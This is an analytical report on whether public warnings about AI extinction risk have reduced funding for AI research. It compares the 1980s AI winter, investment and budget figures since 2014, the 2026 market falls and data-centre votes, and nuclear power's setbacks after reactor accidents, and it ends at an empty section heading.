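Both money and interest did fall in the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems, which were programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. One of the best known, XCON, worked out which parts a customer's new computer needed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and its first version had 480 rules. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40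 million a year. Other companies wanted similar savings. Senator (2026) estimates in *Implications for AI Research* that investment in expert systems was around $1 billion in 1985.

Expert systems needed specialists to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal systems. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, far less than DEC estimated the systems saved. Most companies had much less to save, and they had to compete for AI specialists, whose wages had risen because they were scarce.

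Senator describes other faults in the technology. Expert systems gave unreliable answers to problems at the edge of their knowledge and could not learn, so people had to rewrite the rules whenever the business changed. Even a system that worked well could be of little use. A program that diagnosed diseases, for example, saved doctors little time because diagnosis is a small part of their job. The companies that sold special computers for AI lost business to makers of cheaper general-purpose machines.

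Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and came to market at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas that might not have proved practical, and university-linked start-ups sold both. Companies such as Oracle grew rich from databases, but the market for expert systems collapsed because most customers could not develop the skills to use them. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that customers gave up on expert systems because of the product itself rather than a loss of faith in new software generally.

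DARPA was also disappointed by its Strategic Computing Initiative, launched in 1983. It had promised Congress that the research would have direct military uses, and it chose a self-driving vehicle as a test. The plan assumed that existing AI methods would work on a large scale once computers were fast enough. The speech recognition research went well, but other projects fell short, and DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. The Reagan administration's budget cuts also contributed to DARPA's reduced support for AI, as did Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office that year and cut AI funding deeply because he thought other technologies were more promising.

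He may have cut too much. DARPA-funded work at Carnegie Mellon became an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles. The initiative also paid for software that planned military transport during the 1991 Gulf War. According to a widely repeated estimate, by 1995 the software had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous 30 years. Disappointment can therefore end research that would have been worth the money, which is the same harm Atkinson expected from fear.

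### The 1984 panel and the term "AI winter"

Some AI researchers feared a collapse before it happened. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel held at the field's main American conference in 1984, when companies were hiring anyone with a few months' experience of AI. Drew McDermott of Yale, who organised the discussion, worried that expectations had risen too high. In his worst case, the Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse within five years because its vehicles did not work. Every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence".

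McDermott said that some people already called this an "AI Winter", so he did not coin the term. The name alluded to nuclear winter, the severe cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. Someone had asked him whether nuclear winter meant a cut in funding for nuclear weapons. He thought his worst case was unlikely, but much of it had come true by the end of the decade.

Mitchell Waldrop, who wrote for Science, was more interested in what the public thought. He had just spent several days discussing AI with a varied group at a seminar organised by the novelist Isaac Asimov. They had exaggerated hopes for computers, and he was struck by the "flip side", their exaggerated fears. They worried about surveillance, losing their jobs to machines and becoming cogs in a system they could not control. Waldrop did not think these fears were groundless. He said that if people expected physicists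 to care about arms control and chemists to care about toxic waste, AI researchers should care about the human impact of their work. Ronald Arkin asked for something similar after the Washington panel in 2015. Waldrop did not say that the fears would reduce funding, and they did not include extinction.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought that the opinion of big business mattered to AI's prospects and that public opinion and the press made no difference. Large companies were setting up AI groups with staff who had barely studied the subject, and he expected the results to disappoint their employers. The companies' presidents would then complain to senior Pentagon officials, putting research funding at risk. This sequence resembles Atkinson's, but it begins with disappointed executives instead of frightened voters. Schank was right that companies would lose interest, but it is less clear that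 their complaints influenced DARPA, which had disappointing projects of its own.

Two other speakers were more hopeful. John McDermott, who designed XCON, doubted that disappointed people would withdraw their support. He expected them to learn what AI could really do and to keep paying for it as long as some systems were helpful. Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, said that government funding was hard to start but likely to continue once it had begun. When an audience member reminded him that DARPA had dropped a project on understanding speech in the 1970s, Ohlander answered that the chances of something similar happening again were "nil". DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle three years later, so even someone inside the agency could not predict how long its support would last.

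### How fear of rivals raised budgets

Fear mostly raised AI budgets in these decades. American agencies first paid for machine translation during the Cold War, when they wanted to read Soviet science and were following Soviet work on translation. In the early 1980s Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build more capable computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and the leading promoter of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake America in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the American government invested massively.

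Haigh calls Feigenbaum's campaign "hugely successful". The Strategic Computing Initiative, Britain's Alvey programme and the European ESPRIT programme followed. Feigenbaum also co-founded three companies, so he stood to gain from the spending he recommended. His warning gave politicians a reason to fund the technology, unlike a warning about the technology itself.

Money raised in this way can be easy to lose. Researchers and officials had to promise impressive results soon to get it, and funders could later hold those promises against them. Fear of Japan may therefore have contributed to the AI winter by directing money to goals that nobody could yet reach. In South Korea, however, AI funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

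### Senator's comparison with the present boom

Ted Senator, who presented his paper at the same conference series in 2026, thinks a boom in AI can end in three ways. In "disillusionment", the technology fails to meet inflated expectations and funding disappears, as it did for expert systems. In "realism", people gradually learn what the technology is good for, and the boom fades slowly. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome. He mainly advises researchers to be careful about their claims.

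He sees the same concentration on one technique that he remembers from the 1980s. The number of papers at the conference with large language models in their titles rose from two in 2023 to 264 in 2025. He also cites an MIT project's finding that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Schank expected this sort of result to turn executives against the field.

The fault that did most damage to expert systems was that people had to interview specialists and write down thousands of rules. Language models avoid this by learning from huge amounts of text. Senator wrote soon after the release of GPT-5, and language models have improved a great deal on METR's tests since then. A collapse caused by the technology ceasing to improve now looks less likely than it did when Senator wrote.

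Investors could still be disappointed if AI earns less than they expected. Senator cites a figure of more than $252 billion for corporate investment in AI in 2024. That is over 80 times the 1985 estimate after inflation, although the two figures do not cover quite the same things. With this much invested, a technology could be far more useful than expert systems ever were and still lose money for its investors. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 even though the models were still improving.

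Senator also imagines a disaster that leads to harsh regulation and ends funding, but no earlier AI bust began that way.

### Disappointment and dread

The sponsors of machine translation, the British research council and DARPA all cut funding for AI after it had delivered less than its researchers promised. Cost, office politics and wider budget cuts also played a part. The 1973 law came from distrust of the military. None of these cases shows any sign that funders withdrew because they feared what AI might become. This counts against the mechanism Atkinson described in 2015 and in favour of the cycle of inflated expectations that he has blamed more recently.

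Funders do not always give their real reasons, and a legislator afraid of being linked to a dangerous technology might complain about poor results instead. The British case is the most informative here because Agar could read private correspondence as well as the published report. Even there, the motives historians have found are doubts about usefulness, the price of computers and trouble at Edinburgh.

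Four cases are too few to rule out fear as a cause of funding cuts. Even if fear caused one major cut in four on average, there would be about a 32 per cent chance that it caused none of the four. The cases were also not fully independent, since Lighthill cited the ALPAC committee's findings to support his own. Private investors have since replaced a few government offices as the main funders, and they may react differently.

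The more serious limitation is that none of these cuts followed warnings like those of 2015 or 2023. People in the 1970s had seen the murderous computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and pioneers such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had written about machines that might escape human control. But the heads of the leading laboratories had not told governments that their own work might cause human extinction. The earlier cuts are good evidence that AI can lose funding without anyone being afraid of it, but they don't show what legislators or investors will do when the people building AI say they are afraid of it.

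## What happened to AI and safety funding after the warnings

Warnings that AI might cause human extinction first reached a wide public in 2014, so Atkinson's fear could have come true only after that.

### Private investment since 2014

The table sets the main warnings beside worldwide corporate investment in AI, as Stanford HAI counts it, mergers and share offerings included.

| Year | Main warnings | Investment ($ billion) | Change on the year before |
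|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom's book, Musk, Hawking | 19.0 | +31% |
| 2015 | Open letter on beneficial AI | 25.4 | +34% |
| 2016 | | 33.8 | +33% |
| 2017 | | 53.7 | +59% |
| 2018 | | 79.6 | +48% |
| 2019 | | 103.3 | +30% |
| 2020 | | 221.9 | +115% |
| 2021 | | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | Pause letter (March), extinction statement (May) | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | | 253.0 | +26% |
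| 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September) | 581.7 | +130% |

After the first wave of warnings, investment in AI grew by about a third in 2015 and again in 2016, slightly faster than in 2014. It fell by a fifth in 2023, during the second wave, which could suggest that the warnings did harm, but it had fallen by even more in 2022, before either of the 2023 letters. About three-quarters of the 2023 drop came from mergers and acquisitions, which shrank from $121.4 billion to $82.3 billion and do not necessarily fund new research. Private investment in AI companies fell by only 8 per cent, and investment in generative AI, which had prompted the letters, rose sharply.

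The 2025 figure is weak evidence about the effect of the book published that September, because most of the year was already over. Spending plans for 2026 are more useful. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital projects in 2025, and Tom's Hardware put their plans for 2026 at $725 billion. Amazon's share includes spending on warehouses. These sums shouldn't be added to Stanford HAI's, because AI companies use some of their investors' money to rent computers from these four firms.

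### Losses that the totals could hide

Rising investment does not refute Atkinson, because investment might have risen faster without the warnings. If it would have reached $650 billion in 2025, for example, then alarm cost AI $68 billion, more than the world invested in it in 2015 and 2016 together, and the table would not show the loss. The growth also does not show that alarm attracts money, since ChatGPT could explain both the growth and the alarm.

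In 2025 private investment in AI grew by 160 per cent in the United States, 32 per cent in China and 7 per cent in Europe, according to Stanford HAI. If alarm deters investors, American investment should have suffered most, since most of the executives who signed the extinction statement run American companies. The Chinese figure leaves out state investment funds, which had put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies by 2023. The United States also has both the loudest warnings and the leading AI companies, probably because the people building the most advanced systems have the most to warn about. The comparison therefore can't rule out that alarm slightly reduced American investment, but a large reduction would be hard to reconcile with growth this fast.

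Warnings of catastrophe did not scare investors away from OpenAI or Anthropic, although Huang's version of the argument implies that developers who give such warnings should struggle to raise money. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion. Anthropic, whose chief executive warns about AI's dangers more than most, raised $13 billion that September at a valuation of $183 billion.

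Smaller companies could still have missed out on funding if nervous investors preferred better-known ones. Large deals took most of the money in 2025, and 28 of them exceeded $1 billion, but the number of newly funded AI companies also rose by 71 per cent that year.

### Public research budgets

Atkinson was mainly worried about legislators, whose actions can't be inferred from private investment. Public funding figures are harder to interpret. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, reported on a federal review of AI research from 2020 to 2024, which gave a budget request of $3.1 billion. Of that, $1.9 billion was for "Core AI", the label that NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, uses for projects mainly about AI. The rest was for projects in other fields that also use or study AI. Officials can therefore raise the total without new spending by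 counting more existing projects as partly AI.

The NSF spends about $700 million a year on training AI researchers and building shared facilities, according to *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), a leaflet from the AAU, an association of research universities. That money is at risk because the White House has twice tried to cut the NSF's whole budget by more than half. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that the White House requested $3.9 billion for the 2026 fiscal year and Congress provided $8.75 billion. The amount Congress provided was only 3 per cent less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026).

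For 2027 the White House requested about $4 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF). A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, a cut of 20 per cent, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The subcommittee had proposed the same sum a year earlier, and Congress then provided more.

Legislators, whom Atkinson expected to be frightened by the warnings, have mostly protected research from cuts proposed by an administration that is enthusiastic about AI. The same White House request included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers while cutting research outside defence by 10 per cent (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). The proposed NSF cuts also fall on biology, engineering and the earth sciences, including fields such as geology that no one has called a threat to humanity.

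The 2027 request would also cut the NSF's basic quantum research, a similar field that drew no such warnings, slightly more than its basic AI research. AI would lose 32 per cent of its budget and quantum 37 per cent, according to Granted AI, a company that helps people apply for grants. The NSF as a whole would lose about 54 per cent. If officials were cutting AI out of fear, it should lose more than quantum research. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one proposal, summarised by a company with no special authority on the subject.

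Universities argue for federal research funding by pointing to competition from China. In its leaflet, the AAU says that Chinese research spending has grown more than twice as fast as America's and that federal money keeps America ahead in AI. Edward Feigenbaum made a similar argument about Japan in the 1980s, with great success.

### The market on 14 September 2026

The clearest case of a safety warning hurting AI companies came in September 2026, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

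Technology shares fell sharply on Monday. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10 per cent, according to a CNBC report relayed in 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) ("US Tech Leaders Call for Slower AI Development, AI Shares Fall Worldwide"). The Korean chipmaker SK Hynix lost more than 6 per cent. In New York, Nvidia closed down 3.4 per cent and Micron 5.3 per cent, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

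But the shares of some big AI spenders rose. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that by late morning Alphabet had gained almost 2 per cent, Microsoft 1.6 per cent and Meta 1.4 per cent. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that this made sense because these companies have to keep building data centres to meet demand while AI improves quickly, but can stop building and collect the profits from what they already own if it slows. Nvidia, which sells them the chips, would then lose those sales.

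Investors were therefore betting that spending would slow. Even someone who thinks AI is perfectly safe would sell Nvidia on hearing that its biggest customers may need fewer chips. Nobody who seriously expected extinction within ten years would have a reason to buy Alphabet. Luria doubted that the slowdown was real, because no laboratory had announced a halt to training.

There were also other reasons for shares to fall that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that oil was above $105 a barrel, the yield on 30-year government bonds had reached 5.38 per cent, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at 88 per cent. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost only 0.6 per cent, and it reached a record on 6 October. A fall in share prices does not take money out of a company, though it makes issuing new shares a more expensive way to raise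 funds, and this fall was too brief to matter much.

OpenAI delayed raising money from the public. Altman told Fortune that the company would not list its shares in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (The Jerusalem Post, *Altman says OpenAI's IPO 'won't happen this year'*). This is about the closest known case to what Atkinson predicted, but OpenAI chose to wait, and no investor is known to have turned it down. Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked for the slowdown, filed to go public six weeks later.

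### The larger fall in the autumn

AI shares fell much further at the end of October. The Nasdaq lost more than 3.5 per cent on 30 October as investors worried about AI's enormous cost and whether it would pay off, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026), a summary of a BBC report. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value.

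Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) gives three causes for the fall in tech stocks. Interest rates had risen in late summer, which made borrowing harder for "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave that rent out computers for AI. Investors doubted that spending on AI would earn a good return. The Democrats' victory also made them expect local and national politicians to obstruct new data centres. UBS analysts thought that construction pauses could threaten about 30 per cent of the capacity America was due to add in 2028. The article does not list fear of an AI catastrophe as a cause, and none of the investors and analysts it quoted mentioned it.

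Even the pessimists expected spending to keep rising. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the analyst Dan Ives thought at least a tenth of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in America would now never open. He still expected the big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, with slower growth after that.

The first two causes resemble the doubts about cost and usefulness that ended earlier booms. The third is more relevant to Atkinson's argument, because in both, voters influence investors. He could still be right if the voters were acting on fear of AI.

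### Why voters reject data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten American states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 per cent of voters chose to overturn their council's decision to rezone 546 acres for a data centre, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before.

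Some candidates used data centres against their opponents, the kind of attack Atkinson had expected legislators to fear. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new data centre approvals and defeated the governor. Democrats did well across the country, so nobody can say how many votes the issue moved, but politicians have learned that a link to AI can be a liability.

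Data centres are a political liability more because of electricity bills than because of fears of extinction. In a TrueDot survey of 1,952 registered voters, paid for by OpenAI, 23 per cent said higher bills were their biggest worry about data centres, 15 per cent said harms from AI, 15 per cent said strain on the grid and 13 per cent said water use. Respondents who chose "AI harms" could have meant lost jobs or fake videos as easily as extinction. OpenAI would probably prefer voters to be unhappy about power bills rather than its products, but *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists electricity costs first, followed by local control and the speed of building.

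A rough calculation suggests that worry about AI may have mattered little to the results. The restricting side took 73 per cent of all votes cast. If 15 per cent of voters had backed restrictions because of harms from AI, and all of them had switched sides, the restricting side would still have won with 58 per cent.

How opposition to data centres varies with distance is a better clue to what voters were thinking. When Stockton University asked people in New Jersey about data centres nationally, they split evenly, 40 per cent to 40, but 52 per cent were opposed to them in their own state and 65 per cent in their own town. This suggests that voters were thinking more about noise, water use and power lines, which affect people nearby, than about dangerous AI, which would be no safer in another state.

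The share of voters who say data centres influenced their vote depends on how the question is asked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. TrueDot tested such claims by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced them at all, and then how much, and the figure dropped to 33 per cent. Surveys that ask people how worried they are about AI may overstate their worry in the same way.

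Polls also show support for regulation, but people can support regulation without opposing research. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong rules for AI, reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of American adults wanted such rules, similar to those for medicines. The comparison is a good one because the American government regulates medicines strictly and is also the world's largest public funder of medical research.

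To test Atkinson's mechanism directly, researchers could show a warning of extinction to a random half of a sample and then ask everyone how much the government should spend on AI research. Hoes and Gilardi did the first part in their experiments, but they asked about AI's dangers, not about research spending. Surveying legislators' staff would be even better, because they help write the budgets.

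### What the state laws cost

Atkinson's allies now worry more about regulation than research grants, so the new state laws matter to their case. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents. Both laws resulted partly from the warnings, and California's explicitly addresses catastrophic risk.

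These laws are cheap to obey. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered. Most of the cost of complying is staff time. If a developer needs 20 people at $500,000 each to write frameworks and handle reports, which seems a high estimate, it would spend $10 million a year. That is 2 per cent of revenue for the smallest developer covered and 0.1 per cent for one that earns $10 billion. New York's requirements don't apply to companies below the revenue threshold. An Illinois law will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, which could cost more, especially if auditors need to run their own tests on the largest models.

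By contrast, a town that bans data centres can stop a project worth billions. Oreskovic reported that after the November votes, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every large operator was now wondering whether to build outside the United States. If she is right, local anger over land and power may drive investment abroad, the effect that critics of alarmism expected from safety laws. Atkinson seems to have anticipated some of this. In an article that ITIF summarised in February 2026, he urged governments to speed up the building of data centres and power supplies, and called policy mistakes a bigger danger than a bubble.

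### Where the safety money went

Atkinson's second claim was that alarm would move money from capability research to safety research. The $25 million from Musk and the Leverhulme Foundation in 2015 equalled about 0.1 per cent of that year's corporate investment in AI, and the recipients spent it over several years.

However, Russell and Tegmark also counted OpenAI's founding that December as a billion-dollar investment in "beneficial AI research". Including it would make the total about 40 times higher. OpenAI later said it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Money given to make AI safe had helped to start what became one of the world's leading AI developers, whose products now alarm many safety researchers. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI another $30 million,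 hoping to influence its approach to safety.

Open Philanthropy became the field's most important private donor, and in 2019 it gave $55 million to set up CSET at Georgetown. Because it has so few large donors, safety research has had a funding crisis of its own. The Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed, announced in early 2022 that it might give away up to $1 billion within a year. That November his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI. The fund's staff resigned, and people who had planned research around its grants lost their income.

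Governments also began funding AI safety in 2023. Britain promised an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The United States set up its own institute within NIST, the federal standards agency, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024. The White House has since renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to ASME, the White House requested about $800 million for all of NIST for 2027, down from $1.85 billion. Safety research may therefore be more exposed to government cuts than capability research, which can rely on private investors.

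AI companies probably now spend more on safety than philanthropists do, but they don't publish comparable accounts, and their promises are a poor guide to what they spend. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team's leaders left in May 2024, and the company disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that the team had been struggling to get computing power.

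CSET researchers found that about 2 per cent of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. Safety's share of the money is harder to estimate. Even if safety research had received $5 billion worldwide in 2025, 200 times the total of the two 2015 grants, that would have been less than 1 per cent of corporate investment in AI. Because investment more than doubled in a year, a shift of this size could not have noticeably reduced funding for capability researchers. Atkinson was right that the warnings would bring in money for safety, but wrong to expect that other AI researchers would notice a loss of funding.

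### Spending on nuclear risk

Advocates who want governments to take AI as seriously as nuclear weapons could be asking for very different sums, because private and public spending on nuclear risk are far apart.

Private money for nuclear policy is scarce. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the field's largest donors, announced in 2021 that it would leave and made its last grants over the next few years. An outside evaluation found no clear path to the foundation's ambitious goal of reducing the world's stocks of weapons material. Philanthropists together now give a few tens of millions of dollars a year to reduce nuclear risk. Donors to AI safety probably already give that much, so asking for philanthropic funding equal to that for nuclear risk would be a modest request.

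MacArthur left the nuclear field because it doubted that its money was making enough difference. The danger of nuclear war remained, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following year. AI safety researchers who rely on the size of the danger to keep their donors could also lose them if they have no progress to show.

The American government spends more than $2 billion a year on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, over 200 times what Congress gave the country's AI safety institute for 2024. Much of the nuclear money pays for physical work that has no obvious counterpart in AI, such as removing enriched uranium from research reactors and installing radiation detectors at borders. A government that spent as much on AI safety without similar work to fund might waste much of the money.

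Comparing shares of spending may be fairer than comparing totals. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year. America spends between $2 and $3 on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons for every $100 it spends on its own nuclear forces. This comparison is loose because some of the $95 billion also pays for locks, guards and other protections. The same ratio applied to the $581.7 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2025 would give safety roughly $12 billion to $17 billion, far more than anyone is known to spend on it.

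At least two funders have used the nuclear comparison. Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons five months before he gave his $10 million. In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the 22-word statement on extinction, which mentions nuclear war, in the speech announcing Britain's AI safety institute. The statement helped him justify the institute, but it cannot have been the reason his government first promised the £100 million, because that promise came in April, five weeks before the statement was published.

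## Whether warnings or accidents set back other technologies

AI has not had a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, so nobody can compare what such an accident would do to its funding with what warnings have done. Both sides therefore argue from other technologies. Critics of alarm say that public fear severely set back nuclear power and kept genetically modified crops out of Europe, doing great harm for little reason. People who want more safety work say that the damage came from neglecting safety. If they are right, paying for safety protects a field's income as well as the public.

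In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell blamed neglected safety for nuclear power's setbacks. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on one of the book's chapters, he writes that the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl. According to NDTV, Russell said in 2026 that the head of an AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because it would get governments to regulate AI.

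Ted Senator fears such regulation. He imagines AI companies competing to be first, releasing systems before they understand the risks, and causing a disaster. He thinks the disaster would "almost certainly" bring over-broad rules and dry up funding for research as well as products.

Russell and Tegmark warned ITIF that control failures could reduce public confidence in AI. They used a much smaller example, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones share index down by nearly 1,000 points, most of which it recovered the same day. The example is weak support for their warning, because regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares and firms went on trading by algorithm much as before.

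### American reactors and Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant and partly melted. According to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024), an official report found no injuries, and people in the area received less radiation on average than they normally get from their surroundings in two days. Reactor orders in the United States had collapsed years before the accident, as these figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* show, although many people have since blamed the accident, or the regulators' response to it, for ending reactor building there.

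| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors operable at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1986 | 0 | 2 | 101 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 |

American orders for nuclear reactors fell by 90 per cent between 1973 and 1975. Buyers cancelled 124 reactors in all, 53 of them before 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident.

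Financing problems and weak demand explain much of the slowdown in reactor building. By the end of September 1974 utilities had postponed 70 reactors they had already ordered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Customers were using less electricity than expected, and inflation made it hard to raise capital. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, report that growth in demand fell from about 7 per cent a year to about 3 per cent after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which lengthened the time it would take demand to double from ten years to more than 23. Utilities usually keep 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more. Fear of radiation cannot explain this surplus, because it included power stations of every kind.

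The best evidence that the accident mattered is that utilities abandoned many more reactors partway through construction. Poberejsky and Gex count 32 between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. Abandoning a half-built reactor wastes far more money than dropping an order, so something had made these projects much less attractive. New safety rules probably contributed, but interest rates also peaked at about 20 per cent in those years, and borrowing is a large part of a reactor's cost.

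Poberejsky and Gex go further and estimate that the United States could have had 200 more reactors today without the accident. They use a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match America's record before the accident, and treat the later gap between America and that mix as the accident's effect. The method works only if nothing else set America apart around 1979. But orders had already fallen by then, while reactor numbers were still rising because of orders from 1973 and earlier. A comparison of reactor numbers would therefore count the delayed effect of that fall in orders as an effect of the accident. Koomey and Hultman note that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

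The effects of cost and fear are hard to separate completely, because opponents can raise a project's costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in states with more environmentalist politics. The study presents this as suggestive evidence that local opposition raised costs. But reactor projects in France, Germany and Britain also ran late and over budget, though those countries had no accident like Three Mile Island. The accident and the opposition probably made things worse for American reactors, but neither started the decline.

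### What Chernobyl changed

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 was far more serious, and reactor construction slowed worldwide afterwards. About 20 reactors a year started up in the 15 years before it, but five years later the average was four, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. The article also attributes the slowdown to high construction costs and slower growth in demand. In 1974 American officials projected that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but 500 would have been enough to generate all its electricity that year.

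*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary study of 34 countries, estimates the effect of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. After 1986 the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year than before. The drop was about 0.7 in the 15 countries that were already democracies. In the other 19 it was close to zero, or about 0.3 after adjusting for income or earlier trends.

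From this the three economists estimate that Chernobyl cost the world 389 nuclear plants, a figure that Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) quotes to argue that the lost plants killed many more people than the accident did. The calculation appears to be simple:

0.301 fewer reactors a year × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389

Each plant would have saved about 816,000 years of life by replacing dirtier fuels, for a total of roughly 318 million years. The economists warn readers not to take that total literally. The estimate of 389 plants should also be read with caution, because it includes the whole slowdown since 1986 as an effect of Chernobyl, as if countries would otherwise have kept adding reactors at their old pace for 38 years. In the United States, nobody had ordered a reactor since 1978, so the accident could have reduced the number of plants there only by preventing a revival.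 The number of operable American reactors rose for four years after Chernobyl as utilities finished old projects.

A study of Sweden separates the effect of the accident from the effects of cost and demand much better. Some districts received far more radioactive fallout than others, largely because of where it rained. Mehic (2020), in *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, found that people in high-fallout areas were more likely to vote for the anti-nuclear Green Party, even after he adjusted for their earlier views on nuclear power. The Greens entered parliament in 1988. This is good evidence that an accident can change votes, but such changes do not always lead a country to close its reactors. Sweden is now among the European Union's leading supporters of nuclear power, according to Leicester, Corbet and Bonaparte (2026), in *More countries are turning to nuclear power*.

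Chernobyl also seems to have made existing opponents more effective. The fossil fuel industry had lobbied against nuclear power since the 1950s without stopping the spread of reactors, but Makarin and colleagues find that its donations to American politicians were associated with more anti-nuclear votes only after 1986. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power after the accident. The American result does not prove that the money bought votes, because donors may have given to politicians who were already changing their minds.

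Some reactions to accidents made little sense on safety grounds. After a tsunami flooded the Fukushima plant, Germany closed about half its reactors, although they faced no comparable tsunami risk. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that the extra air pollution cost German society €3–8 billion a year. They also find that democracies kept old reactors running longer because they built so few new ones, and that the old reactors were more likely to have accidents. Fear of a technology can therefore make it less safe, which supports Atkinson's side of the argument, even though an accident caused the fear in this case.

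Not every country retreated from nuclear power. France still gets nearly 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, while Germany shut down its last three in 2023. All ten reactors whose construction began in 2025 were in China or Russia, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The president of the European Commission now calls Europe's move away from nuclear power a "strategic mistake".

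### Gene therapy after 1999

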